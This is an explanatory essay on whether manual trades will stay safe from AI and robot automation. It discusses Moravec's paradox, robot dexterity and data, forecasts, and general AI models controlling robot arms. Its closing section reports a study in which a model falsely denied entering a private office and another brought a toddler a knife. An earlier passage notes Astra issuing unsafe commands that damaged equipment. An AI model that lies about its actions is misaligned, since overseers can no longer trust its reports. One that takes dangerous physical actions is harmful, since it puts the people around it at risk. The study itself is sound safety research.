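# Is Physical Labor a Lasting Human Refuge from AI Automation?

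## Moravec's paradox and the claim about jobs built on it

Physical work is the part of a job that requires moving, handling or operating things, such as fitting pipes, wiring houses, lifting patients or driving trucks. In the 2020s AI systems have taken over a good deal of desk work and much less physical work. This has raised the question of whether manual jobs offer a refuge, meaning work people can still get at a living wage after AI does most cognitive work. Families now discuss this idea when they talk about careers. *In the age of AI, should we tell our kids to become bricklayers?* (Alter, 2026) quotes the journalist Annie Lowrey, who wrote in The Atlantic that demand for legal associates in their twenties had "plummeted" while demand for pipe fitters and crane operators of the same age had "soared".

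People who call manual work a refuge may mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that machines will take over manual work later than cognitive work, perhaps by only a few years. A stronger claim is that the delay will last decades, long enough for someone who trains as an electrician today to finish a career. The strongest is that machines will never take over some manual work. Evidence for the first claim is not evidence for the second, and evidence for either does little to support the third.

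Most versions of the claim draw on Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers are often good at reasoning tasks that people find hard, but bad at the perception and movement that people find easy.

### What Moravec observed and what he expected

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the paradox its usual wording in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers could fairly easily reach "adult level performance on intelligence tests or playing checkers", but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. He was generalizing from laboratory experience. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalled that researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Programs that only reasoned did about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot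 programs needed hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed altogether. Two decades later, Carnegie Mellon had desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but the robots available to move the pieces were still unreliable.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Human beings and their ancestors survived for hundreds of millions of years by seeing and moving, so natural selection organized large parts of the brain to do those tasks efficiently. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People do it badly, but they had nothing better to compare themselves with until computers arrived. Moravec also estimated the size of the gap by comparing nerve circuits in the retina with computer programs that detect the same edges and motions. By his estimate, an average computer of 1991 was a million times better than people at arithmetic, roughly equal to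 them at chess and theorem proving, and a million times worse at perception and the control of movement.

A shortfall of that kind is a matter of quantity, and Moravec expected faster hardware to close it. In *Mind Children* he predicted that machines would equal humans within forty years, in perception and interaction as well as reasoning. In 1991 he laid out generations of robots decade by decade, ending after 2050 with machines that could replace people "in every essential task". His best-known image, from *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), is a landscape of human competence, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Computing power rises like a flood, which he thought would cover the peaks "within another half century", or by about 2048. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000)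 he granted that computing by itself would leave construction, repair, cleaning and transport "in human hands", then described the robots that would take them over. Moravec therefore expected machines to take over manual work later, but he did not expect any essential part of it to stay human for good.

Moravec's dates were too early, though. In 1991 he predicted that robots would clean bathrooms, cook meals from fresh ingredients and tune up cars by about 2010. Newman (2026) points out in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that in September 2026 the public still had no general-purpose robot to try out, only demonstration videos.

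### From an observation about machines to a forecast about jobs

The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker applied the paradox to jobs in *The Language Instinct* (1994). He wrote that the lesson of thirty-five years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". He concluded that the coming machines endangered the jobs of stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks were secure "for decades to come".

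Three decades after that forecast, gardeners and cooks still have their jobs, and Nordqvist (2026), in *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI*, reports that US projections show demand for cooks growing through 2035. Receptionists have less reason to feel secure, because they spend much of the day answering questions, which software can now do. Answering a question was one of Pinker's four examples of what a four-year-old can do and engineers could not reproduce, along with recognizing a face, lifting a pencil and walking across a room. Software can now recognize faces too. Pinker had grouped physical skills with other skills that come naturally to people, and the physical ones have been harder to automate.

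The economist David Autor explained the same pattern differently in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), starting from the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can tell. Programmers of conventional software must write out every step of a task, so they can't program one whose rules people follow but can't state. Autor preferred this account to Moravec's because it explains both halves of the paradox. Logic and arithmetic are easy to write down because people invented them as explicit rules, while balance, grip and common sense evolved and have to be reverse-engineered.

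The two accounts disagree about which workers are safe. Autor's examples of tasks that are hard for computers include cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl and organizing a closet, but also writing a persuasive paragraph and developing a hypothesis. In his view, computers displace clerks and machine operators in the middle of the pay scale, but not professionals or cleaners. US employment did move that way between 1979 and 2012, as sales, office, production and operative jobs fell from 60 percent of the total to 46 percent.

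Autor also suggested a way around the obstacle, which is to build machines that infer unwritten rules from human examples. Language models did this with text and can now write persuasive paragraphs, but organizing a closet has proved harder to automate. Both tasks depend on tacit knowledge, so the difference is probably because people have left behind vast amounts of writing and no comparable record of what their hands do. If so, tacit knowledge protects workers from automation only until someone collects examples of their work.

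### Erdil's argument from the size of the genome

The most careful recent version comes from *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024) by Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI. Erdil thought Moravec's explanation was partly right but could not be correct as stated, because age alone does not make a skill hard to copy. Basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do.

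Erdil begins by comparing how much information the brain and the genome hold. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, so describing them at one byte each would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which Erdil puts at 400 megabytes, though two bits per base pair would give about 750. By either figure, the genome is too small by a factor of more than 100,000 to hold the settings of the synapses. It can hold the brain's layout, its procedure for learning and some basic instincts, but each person has to learn the rest. Evolution therefore did the equivalent of tuning how a neural network trains, rather than training the network itself.

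Erdil next compares brains with AI systems, estimating that a brain performs the equivalent of 10^14 to 10^16 arithmetic operations a second, about as many as a single high-end AI chip of 2024. A person lives roughly a billion seconds by age 30. Multiplying the two gives 10^23 to 10^25 operations for the brain's whole training. Leading AI models already used at least that much computation and far more data, so where they still did worse than people, the brain had to have better algorithms.

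Erdil expects those better algorithms for skills that meet two conditions. The skill must be old, because natural selection works slowly, and doing it better must have greatly helped survival and reproduction. Perception and motor control meet both conditions, while abstract reasoning is too recent to meet the first. Communication is old, but a good communicator among poor ones gains little, so selection hardly improved it until human culture began to develop quickly.

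Erdil argues that heavy evolutionary selection for an ability leaves little variation between people, so the variation we see today is a sign of how heavily that ability was selected for. Nobody inherits a metabolism ten times as efficient as a neighbor's, but one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another. People judge how hard a task is by how far the best performers outdo the median, so they rate chess as harder than language and language as harder than muscle control. Erdil thinks the true order is the reverse. He expects AI to automate a task earlier the wider the gap is between the median person and the best person with the same amount of training. He also expects earlier automation where training data is plentiful.

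Erdil expects AI to automate early the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, art that needs no motor skill, and the parts of senior management that people can do remotely. He expects the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons, among others, to take longer because it needs dexterity, meaning skilled handling guided by touch and force as well as sight. He does not treat jobs as protected just because people do them in person, as teachers and pharmacists do.

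Two years on, the order has broadly held. AI has advanced most in mathematics and programming, and Newman says virtually all of its visible progress has been in knowledge work. The AI company Anthropic scored US job tasks by how well present-day robots can perform them. Its *What work can robots do?* (2026) reports that robots can do little of the work of nurses or general repairers, even in highly controlled environments. Plumbers also rank near the bottom in several rankings of exposure to AI, but this is weaker evidence because such rankings mostly concern software. For example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' August 2026 comparison combines five outside measures, and Nordqvist explains that two of them use records of how people use AI systems.

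Within physical work, the order in which jobs are automated fits the paradox less neatly. Anthropic found that robots can already perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the US, though mostly in limited settings, and that driving and warehouse jobs are highly exposed. Yet driving depends on vision, which is among the skills that evolution has selected for longest and most heavily, and Erdil expected any job with high demands on perception to be difficult to automate. The jobs that have resisted automation are those that require manual dexterity. Robots fail at nursing and repair even in controlled environments, so the disorder of homes and hospital wards can't be the only obstacle.

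Erdil calls his picture speculative, and it predicts the order in which jobs will be automated but not the dates. It is equally consistent with plumbers outlasting programmers by three years or by forty. It also counts against the claim that some manual work will never be automated. If people learn their motor skills during life, starting from a genome that fits into a few hundred megabytes, then a compact procedure for learning those skills exists. Moravec had made an early form of this argument in 1998, and he added that machines have an advantage over animals because engineers can copy what one robot has learned into all the others, while every animal must learn for itself. The claim that manual jobs will last decades longer than others needs a further premise, such as the one the roboticist Rodney Brooks takes from the sense of touch.

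### Narayanan's objection

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the paradox describes a real pattern and says that nobody has ever tested it. A test would rate a sample of tasks by how hard each one is for people and for AI, then plot the results. He uses a grid of four boxes to show that the first problem is choosing the sample.

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
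|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is; playing tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Picking hit songs; predicting stock prices; reading undeciphered scripts |

Programmers solve tasks that are easy for both people and machines every day without anyone remarking on it. Tasks that are hard for both see almost no progress, so serious researchers tend to leave them alone. The field is interested in tasks like soccer, which are easy for people but hard for machines, because people prove that they can be done. It is also interested in tasks like web search, which are hard for people but easy for machines, because they are useful. Someone who looks only at these last two kinds of task will find that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines and vice versa, even if no such relation holds across tasks in general.

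Narayanan's historical example is computer vision, which people cited as a case of the paradox until around 2012 or 2013, when deep learning sharply improved object recognition. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind deep learning in the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared, but had not yet run them on graphics processors. He concludes that the supposed difficulty of robotics offers "false comfort", because a similar breakthrough could come there at any time.

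The selection effect is a serious problem for the paradox as a law about all tasks, but less so for a claim about jobs, because AI researchers did not choose which tasks employers pay for. We can therefore ask which paid tasks machines still can't do. Anthropic estimates that robots or language models could do about 80 percent of job tasks, measured by working time. The rest are highly interpersonal or need physical skills that robots lack, which is close to two of the peaks in Moravec's landscape, social interaction and hand-eye coordination. The vision example is a harder objection to answer. Machines did learn to recognize objects after they learned to play chess, as the paradox implies, but the paradox did not indicate when that would happen. Someone who concludes from the paradox alone that a change is decades away could have made the same mistake about vision in 2011.

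Another argument in the essay, which was online by February 2026, no longer holds for mathematics and theoretical computer science. Narayanan argued that reasoning had never been the easy part for AI. Programs reasoned well in closed domains with fixed rules, such as chess, but reasoning that could replace experts in law or scientific research was "still very much unsolved". Later in 2026, AI systems proved conjectures in mathematics and theoretical computer science that specialists had failed to settle for decades. He had suggested that AI improves slowly where nothing can check its answers quickly. That may still hold for law, since a computer can verify a proof but not a legal argument. Still, the progress in research supports the part of the paradox he attacked hardest, the claim that reasoning is easy for AI.

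### A job index that assumes the paradox

Some labor market studies start from the paradox. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) treats it as the best explanation of why physical labor resists AI. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, turned Erdil's argument into scores for US occupations. Schaal used O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that divides more than 900 occupations into about 19,000 tasks. Three language models rated the tasks from 0 to 2 on four properties: how much performance varies between people, how much training data exists, how much tacit knowledge the task takes, and how far the brain's algorithms are ahead of AI's. Schaal averaged the four ratings equally and gave an occupation's core tasks double weight. Management, science and engineering jobs scored as the most exposed, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least.

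This ranking is weak evidence that builders are safe. Schaal took three of the four properties from Erdil's essay and the fourth, tacit knowledge, from Autor's paper, and he checks the theory by comparing the ranking with Erdil's own list of predictions. If the models rate roofing as a task with little variation between people and little training data, the formula gives it low exposure, whether or not a robot can lay shingles. Schaal concedes that the instructions may also have steered the models by giving debugging software as an example of a task with abundant data.

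The index correlates at 0.72 with an earlier one by Eloundou and colleagues (2024), which Schaal counts in its favor. But Eloundou and colleagues also had a language model rate O\*NET tasks. Human raters largely agreed with that model, but the humans and the model were all judging what AI could do from written descriptions. Their agreement suggests that such ratings are stable. Testing the paradox would require first measuring variation between people, then recording which tasks machines actually took over and in what order.

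## The case that manual work stays human for decades

Moravec's paradox suggests an order of automation but gives no dates, so it can't show on its own that manual work will stay human for decades. Roboticists who expect such a long delay mostly argue that robots have nothing like the human sense of touch and that nobody has a record of physical skill comparable to the text on the internet. Rodney Brooks has made the fullest argument from touch. He ran a robotics group at MIT for many years, and his companies have built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and robots for factories and warehouses.

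### Brooks on touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks attacked the business plan of companies such as Tesla and Figure. These companies make humanoid robots, which are shaped roughly like people so that they can use tools and work in places made for people. The companies expect the robots to do existing manual jobs without anyone rearranging the work. The robots would need hands about as capable as a person's, and Brooks calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect this within decades.

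Robot hands have changed little in sixty years. The dominant design is still the parallel-jaw gripper, two fingers that move together and apart, which engineers developed in the mid-1960s. One German supplier sells more than 1,000 varieties. The other common hand is a set of suction cups. Many laboratories have built hands with jointed fingers, but Brooks says nobody has made one strong, tough and long-lasting enough for industry.

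Companies building humanoid robots hope that machine learning will succeed where hand-written control methods failed. Tesla trains its Optimus robot on video of workers folding shirts and picking things up, recorded by five cameras on their helmets and backpacks. Other teams have a person steer a robot remotely through a short task hundreds of times, then train a neural network to imitate the recordings. Benjie Holson, a colleague whom Brooks quotes, says these recordings are limited because the operator has no sense of touch, gets no force feedback from the robot's wrists, can do little with the fingers except open and close them, and works only to within one to three centimeters. That is enough to fold a towel, but Holson has proposed harder tests that any eight-year-old could pass, such as hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out or cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand.

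Supporters of the learning approach point to speech recognition, image recognition and language models, where training on huge datasets beat methods that relied on human expertise. Brooks replies that in all three cases engineers first shaped the raw signal:

- **Speech.** Software boosts the high frequencies that distinguish consonants, cuts the sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and splits each frame into frequency bands. These methods come from telephone engineers, who had to work out what a distant listener needs to hear.
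- **Images.** Software lays the pixels out in a grid, and the network then looks for the same patterns everywhere in it. Its design goes back to studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys.
- **Text.** Software cuts English into about 50,000 kinds of word or word fragment, called tokens. It turns each token into a list of numbers that reflects how people use it (12,288 numbers in GPT-3).

People have long been able to record speech, pictures and words and send them to someone far away, but they can't capture a touch, store it or play it back to another person. Brooks therefore thinks engineers don't yet know what data a system for learning dexterity should take in.

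The hand provides a great deal of sensory information. The hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip, according to work Brooks cites by Roland Johansson, who studies touch at Umeå University in Sweden. Researchers have found fifteen families of nerve cells involved in touch, and other sensors in the muscles and tendons register stretch and force. In a video from Johansson's laboratory, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anesthetic numbs her fingertips, she drops and fumbles matches and takes about four times as long to light one, using the feeling that remains in the rest of her hand.

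Language is the weakest of Brooks's three comparisons because, by his own account, software learns both the tokens and their numbers from text with little human guidance. Language models also show that people can be wrong about which data a machine needs. Brooks recalls that everyone expected them to need some experience of the things words refer to, but they worked without it. Robots might likewise work with a substitute for human touch. When a reader suggested other sensors, such as infrared or ultrasound, Brooks answered that he had no objection to them and was claiming only that ordinary cameras would not be enough.

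His argument therefore counts against one way of training robots. He predicts a long delay because he thinks research turns into products slowly. He praises an MIT experiment in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand attached and feels the forces on the robot's joints, but he expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

### Falling robots and the next fifteen years

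Brooks also thinks that walking humanoids are too dangerous to work beside people. Human legs are springy and recycle energy through the tendons, but humanoids are stiff, and their motors pump in energy to keep them upright when they start to tip. If the robot falls, its metal legs can swing fast enough to injure someone badly. Larger humanoids are more dangerous than the small ones that seem safe, because doubling a robot's height multiplies its mass by eight and, Brooks estimates, its energy by at least as much. He advises people to stay three meters away from a full-size walking robot. Until someone designs a safer one, he expects no humanoid to be certified for spaces shared with people, which would rule them out of nursing and home care.

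A commenter who appears to work on Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics, replied that industry routinely keeps robots in separate cells, and called 24 months a conservative estimate for a robot that could safely leave its cell. That estimate applies to industrial sites, where managers can control who walks past, and doesn't cover a robot lifting a frail patient in a bedroom.

Brooks expects plenty of robots by about 2040. He predicts that people will still call them humanoids, but that they will roll on wheels, have one, two or three arms, and often use plain grippers. He expects many to specialize in jobs that people do now. His forecast is less reassuring for manual workers than his title suggests. If a wheeled machine could pull cable through a building, a contractor would need fewer electricians, even though no robot could replace an electrician outright. Brooks has a commercial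 stake in this forecast, since his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes for money with humanoid firms.

In a later post, Brooks adds that household electricity, container shipping and other technologies that reshaped the economy each took more than 50 years of continuous large-scale use to do it. If robots follow that pattern, someone training for a manual trade today could retire before robots have a similar effect. But his figure is for a whole economy, and a single trade could change much sooner.

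### The shortage of data

Even a robot with excellent hands would need examples to learn from, and these are scarce. Ken Goldberg is a roboticist at Berkeley and a co-founder of Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting machines. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), he estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all the text and images used to train a large AI model. A robot needs video paired with the motor commands that produced each movement, and the largest dataset of that kind then reported held about one year. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), which covers models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, similarly estimates that a leading collection of robot data has about 1/200,000 as many tokens as the text collections used to train language models.

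Substitutes for robot data also have faults. Goldberg explains that simulation works for walking, flying and even backflips but is unreliable for handling objects, because tiny errors in friction or contact spoil the result. An error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software can't recover finger motion from it precisely enough. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, notes that captioned images from the web help a robot identify a cup but don't show how hard to grip it.

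Goldberg points out that at a rate of one year of data per year, robots would need 100,000 years to catch up. Nobody expects that rate to last, because companies can collect data faster by spending more. Yao Maoqing, a co-founder of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, has estimated that a robot able to work straight out of the box might need 100 million hours of data, according to Huxiu's *六位具身智能大佬同台* (2026), an account of an industry panel in Shanghai. That is about 11,000 years of data, which 50,000 people working full time could record in one year. At $30 an hour, their wages would total $3 billion, which the biggest technology companies could afford.

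Researchers are still working with far less data. *UniWAM* (2026), a robot model from October, was trained on about 10,000 hours of data, half of it recordings of human hands. Filming people speeds up collection. In the four tasks tested in *Duet* (2026), a person took an average of 42 seconds to demonstrate a task by hand and 228 seconds by steering robots.

Some firms have begun to record skilled tradespeople at work. On October 6, 2026, the data company HUMXN (2026) announced that it would pay in full for plumbing, electrical, heating and cooling, air-duct and carpet-cleaning visits in Minneapolis, Chicago and Miami. The technician wears recording equipment throughout the visit, and HUMXN turns the recordings into training data for AI and robotics companies. It wants to capture what technicians examine, which tools they choose, how they react when conditions change and how they decide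 that a repair has worked. Autor thought this tacit knowledge kept programmers from automating such jobs.

HUMXN's announcement doesn't include the number of visits or hours, so the program may be small. Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities* describes the equipment as wearable sensors that record video. If they record only video, Brooks's objection applies, because a robot could learn from the footage where a plumber looks for a leak but not how tight a fitting should feel.

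Goldberg prefers to use robots for narrow jobs, combining conventional engineering with machine learning, and to let them gather data as they work. Ambi's machines collected 22 years' worth of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. That is much faster than the rate behind his 100,000-year figure, but the data all comes from one kind of task. He accepts that general-purpose robots will eventually be common and disputes only how soon that will happen.

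Other roboticists doubt that more data is the answer. At a conference in Atlanta in May 2025, researchers formally debated whether data would solve robotics, and MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes the field as divided. In *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics rejects the premise that more training data will be enough, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that the methods that worked for language do not work for robots. If they are right, $3 billion of recordings would not be enough to produce a robot plumber, and the delay would depend on a discovery whose timing nobody can predict.

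### What forecasters have said

Several groups have estimated when physical work will be automated, but they answered very different questions. The vote most favorable to human workers took place in October 2025 at a large robotics conference in Hangzhou. Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?* reports that about 3,000 people attended a debate there on whether humanoids would replace most human workers by 2050. About 80 percent voted no before the debate and 90 percent did afterwards. Goldberg, who co-wrote the published account, told the magazine that these were people who worked with robots and knew their limits. He expects carpenters, plumbers, electricians and mechanics to remain necessary "for a very long time".

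The vote is weaker evidence than those percentages suggest. The motion was that humanoids will "soon" replace most workers, both in the program, according to AIhub's *What's coming up at IROS2025* (2025), and in the published version, *Humanoids will soon replace most human workers* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Some voters may have been thinking of 2030 rather than 2050. More than half of the 8,004 people registered for the conference were students, according to *Advancing the Human–Robot Frontiers Through Global Collaboration* (Han, Guo and Wang, 2026). Goldberg credits the swing during the debate to Andra Keay, who argued that US unemployment had stayed roughly constant through the arrival of cars, computers and mobile phones. Her argument concerns the total number of jobs, which could hold steady even if robots took over plumbing and plumbers moved to other work.

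Surveys of AI researchers have produced the most distant dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked 774 researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers had adopted the machines. The combined forecast in 2023 gave a 50 percent chance by 2116. A year earlier the date had been 2164, and in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) it was 122 years away. These dates are for the last occupation to become automatable, which may not be a manual one. They also depend heavily on wording. When the 2023 survey asked about every task instead of every occupation, the forecast date was about 70 years earlier, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job.

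The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert forecast of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives this century. Its definition of artificial general intelligence covers only mainly non-physical occupations, so the forecast does not indicate when robots will do manual work such as plumbing.

Forecasts about robots as products are much nearer. In July 2026, Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* gave a 74 percent chance, based on 112 forecasters, that a robot able to learn new tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 by then. A clumsy robot might qualify. The six robotics specialists on the panel that Huxiu covered expected a "ChatGPT moment" for robots within two to five years. Only Yao defined this, as a robot that follows open-ended instructions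 and succeeds at common tasks 70 to 80 percent of the time, which is too unreliable for paid work such as plumbing. Yao himself predicted two years, but Ang (2026), in *Humanoids will have their 'GPT-3.5' moment within 5 years*, quotes him in September giving three to five as the general view. Wang Xingxing, founder of the humanoid maker Unitree, said in August that truly versatile humanoids could be five to ten years off if progress is slow, as International Business Times' *Unitree Founder Says Humanoid Robots May Take a Decade* (2026) reports.

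Robot makers and enthusiasts have often been too optimistic about timing, as Moravec was about household robots. Honda unveiled its walking humanoid ASIMO in 2000, and Sony developed a small one called QRIO in 2003 but never sold it. In January 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that humanoids would match human ability within the year. *Media Monitor* reports that in October the most advanced robots were still highly likely to fail at anything outside their training data.

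Recent forecasts of AI in general, by contrast, have underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, even less. Robotics may not outpace forecasts in the same way, because robots need new hardware, such as hands, and software doesn't. But these errors are a reason to put less weight on surveys of experts.

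### Demand for trades today

Employers still want manual workers, from Lowrey's young pipe fitters to the cooks in the official US projections. Goldberg adds that the country has a nursing shortage and an aging population. Even HUMXN has to pay human plumbers to get its recordings. This is good evidence that robots can't yet compete for such jobs, but employers hire to meet current needs, so their demand for workers doesn't show whether robots will be able to compete in 2045.

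Low scores for exposure to AI are no better as a forecast, because they mostly measure exposure to software. A chatbot can't solder a joint, so plumbing scores low whether robot plumbers are two years away or fifty. Exposure to software and exposure to robots can differ widely. A language model can't drive a taxi, for example, but Waymo's robot taxis already carry passengers in several US cities.

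The difference matters most to people choosing a trade. Someone who starts an apprenticeship at 20 in 2027 will be only 33 when Brooks's fifteen-year forecast ends, and won't turn 65 until 2072.

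## The case that the refuge is temporary

For robots to take over the manual trades well before 2072, robotics would have to advance much faster than it has for most of the past sixty years. People who expect such a speedup give three reasons. General AI models, built mainly for language and images, can now control robots. These models also do some of the engineering that makes robots work. And robots good enough for factory jobs could help build more robots, so their numbers would multiply. There is already a lot of evidence that AI models can control robots and some that they can help engineer them, but the multiplication of robots is still mostly a prediction.

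### How a language model moves a robot arm

Language models connected to robots used to do only the planning. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes SayCan, a 2022 Google system. Its language model could break cleaning up a spill into steps such as fetching a rag, but other software had to move the arm.

A year later Google researchers built the first vision-language-action model, RT-2. They took a language model that could already interpret images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. RT-2 takes a written instruction and a camera image and outputs the gripper's next position and rotation. The robot moves, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle repeats. The largest version could issue only one to three commands a second, which is too slow for many tasks. RT-2 and its successors are robot foundation models, large models trained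 on varied data to control robots across many tasks.

A coding agent, a general model that writes and runs programs, controls a robot differently. *VICTR* (2026) includes a small trial of one, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra first wrote a program that connected to the robot, sent it target positions 30 times a second and enforced safety stops. It then repeatedly examined the camera images, planned one to three seconds of movement and passed the plan to the program. Ordinary code handles the work that has to be fast, so the model has time to work out what to do next.

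A vision-language-action model needs recordings of robots at work, which are scarce. *JustRUA* (2026) describes general models that control robots without any robot training. If these general models become good enough, nobody will need to collect 100,000 years of recordings.

### General models against dedicated ones

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested Astra on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tabletop tasks for a two-armed robot. Astra chose every target position for the grippers, and simple software worked out the joint movements. It completed 22.5 percent of 2,100 attempts, more than any of the 40 dedicated robot models in the public ranking. The best of those, DM0.5, completed 19.3 percent. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 completed 0.9 percent with the same set-up, so this ability appeared suddenly.

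Astra won because it was better at understanding what to do. On open-ended tasks, such as picking out the object that an instruction describes, it succeeded 31 percent of the time and DM0.5 only 2 percent. DM0.5 did better on precision tasks, succeeding 17 percent of the time compared with 4 percent for Astra. Astra never inserted tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did in 59 percent of attempts. Astra also had help from a written description of each task and its scoring, which Zhang and colleagues did not give the dedicated models.

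*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites this study and one by Yang, Khetan and Zhang at Nvidia as evidence that Astra beat the best vision-language-action models at handling objects. On RoboDojo, Astra beat them on average but not at precise work, which fitting pipes requires.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Astra's success rate on RoboDojo rose to 81.9 percent when it could study demonstrations in advance and take up to ten times the usual number of steps. The extra steps alone roughly tripled the success rate, because Astra could notice a failed grasp and try again, and precision tasks gained the most.

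Retrying a failed task is easy in a simulator, but the same team found that real robots couldn't raise their success rate as easily by taking more time, because of safety rules, mechanical limits and the need to act in real time. A plumber who cracks a fitting, for example, can't undo the damage by trying again. Across eight real robot set-ups, Astra did well at picking things up from a table but struggled with soft materials, precise contact and long tasks. Zhang and colleagues had to stop their own tests on real robots after Astra repeatedly issued unsafe commands and damaged equipment.

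### How fast robot control is improving

Playground, a company that sells evaluations of robot models, combines many benchmarks into one index. Its paper *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) uses the index to estimate the leading model's odds of outscoring π0, the best robot model in the index in October 2024, on a given benchmark. The paper reports that these odds doubled about every five months for two years, then about every five weeks from September 2026. By late November, the leader was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with odds of about 100 to 1.

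Those odds exaggerate the practical change. A model that finishes a fifth of its tasks will nearly always outscore one that finishes a fifteenth, but neither is reliable enough to do a job. A more useful measure is the share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80 percent of the time. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, that share rose from 17 to 25 percent in a year, then to 43 percent in the next three months.

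The five-week doubling time is also based on very few releases. GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 added 281 points within eight days, about three-quarters of the three-month gain. Two or three more releases could confirm the new pace or show that it was a single jump. Dedicated robot models have stayed on the slower trend.

Playground benefits when developers take robot benchmarks seriously, but Zhang and colleagues, who are not involved in its index, also found that a general model outperformed the dedicated ones. Playground's newer results suggest that the weakness in precision that the group found is shrinking. The leading model's odds of success on precision tasks did not measurably improve in the year to August 2026, then rose 21-fold in three months.

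Playground thinks the cause is that AI companies have begun to train their general models specifically for robots. Across 21 language models, the better coders are mostly better at controlling robots too, but GPT-6.2 Astra scores 382 points higher at robot control than its coding results predict. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon improved greatly at coding and much less at robot control. Playground admits that public results can't settle the cause. If Playground is right, the companies with the most money in AI are now working on robots, but smarter models won't automatically bring further progress, which may again depend on robot data.

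### The cost of a finished task

Playground reports that the best language model still fully completes only one in ten of the hardest tasks on a version of RoboDojo with real robot arms. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in model fees, including the time and money spent on failed attempts. At that success rate, each attempt takes about three minutes and costs about $12.

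Playground forecasts that if the pace since September continues, the top model would finish nine in ten of those tasks by late 2027, at about $12 and three minutes each, even if the cost of an attempt doesn't fall. At the slower two-year pace, it would finish about a quarter of them, at around $46 per success.

A controller as slow as Astra has little use in factories. Huxiu's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) compares it with a loading station on a BMW production line, whose full cycle lasts 37 seconds. Astra took 18.56 seconds to make a single decision, and putting a pen into a holder took it four hours and cost $55.

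Engineers can cut these costs without waiting for a better model. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) reports robot agents running on Astra with a 14 percent higher success rate and 65 percent fewer tokens. Engineers can also have a small, fast robot model propose movements and Astra check them. Huxiu reports that this raised one robot model's success rate from 5.8 to 25.8 percent without retraining. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), such combinations also beat Astra alone in several object-handling tests.

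For some years, working robots will probably use a large remote model together with a smaller one on board. Williams points out that Astra is far too large to run on board, so a robot would need its own smaller model in case the internet connection failed. Which model moves the arm makes little difference to workers, as long as the two together can do the job at an acceptable price.

### Safety outside the text window

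Robots in homes and hospitals also have to behave safely, and a model's good behavior in conversation is a poor guide to how safely it will control a robot. In December 2026 Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday situations. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless when a situation was described in writing, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they ran a simulated robot in it. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs.

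Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had gone in, so not every failure was a mistake of perception. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so these rates don't predict how often a household robot would fail. But they mean that a developer can't clear a robot for home care by testing its model in text. Humans may therefore keep doing nursing and child care for longer than equally difficult warehouse work, where a mistake is less likely to hurt anyone.

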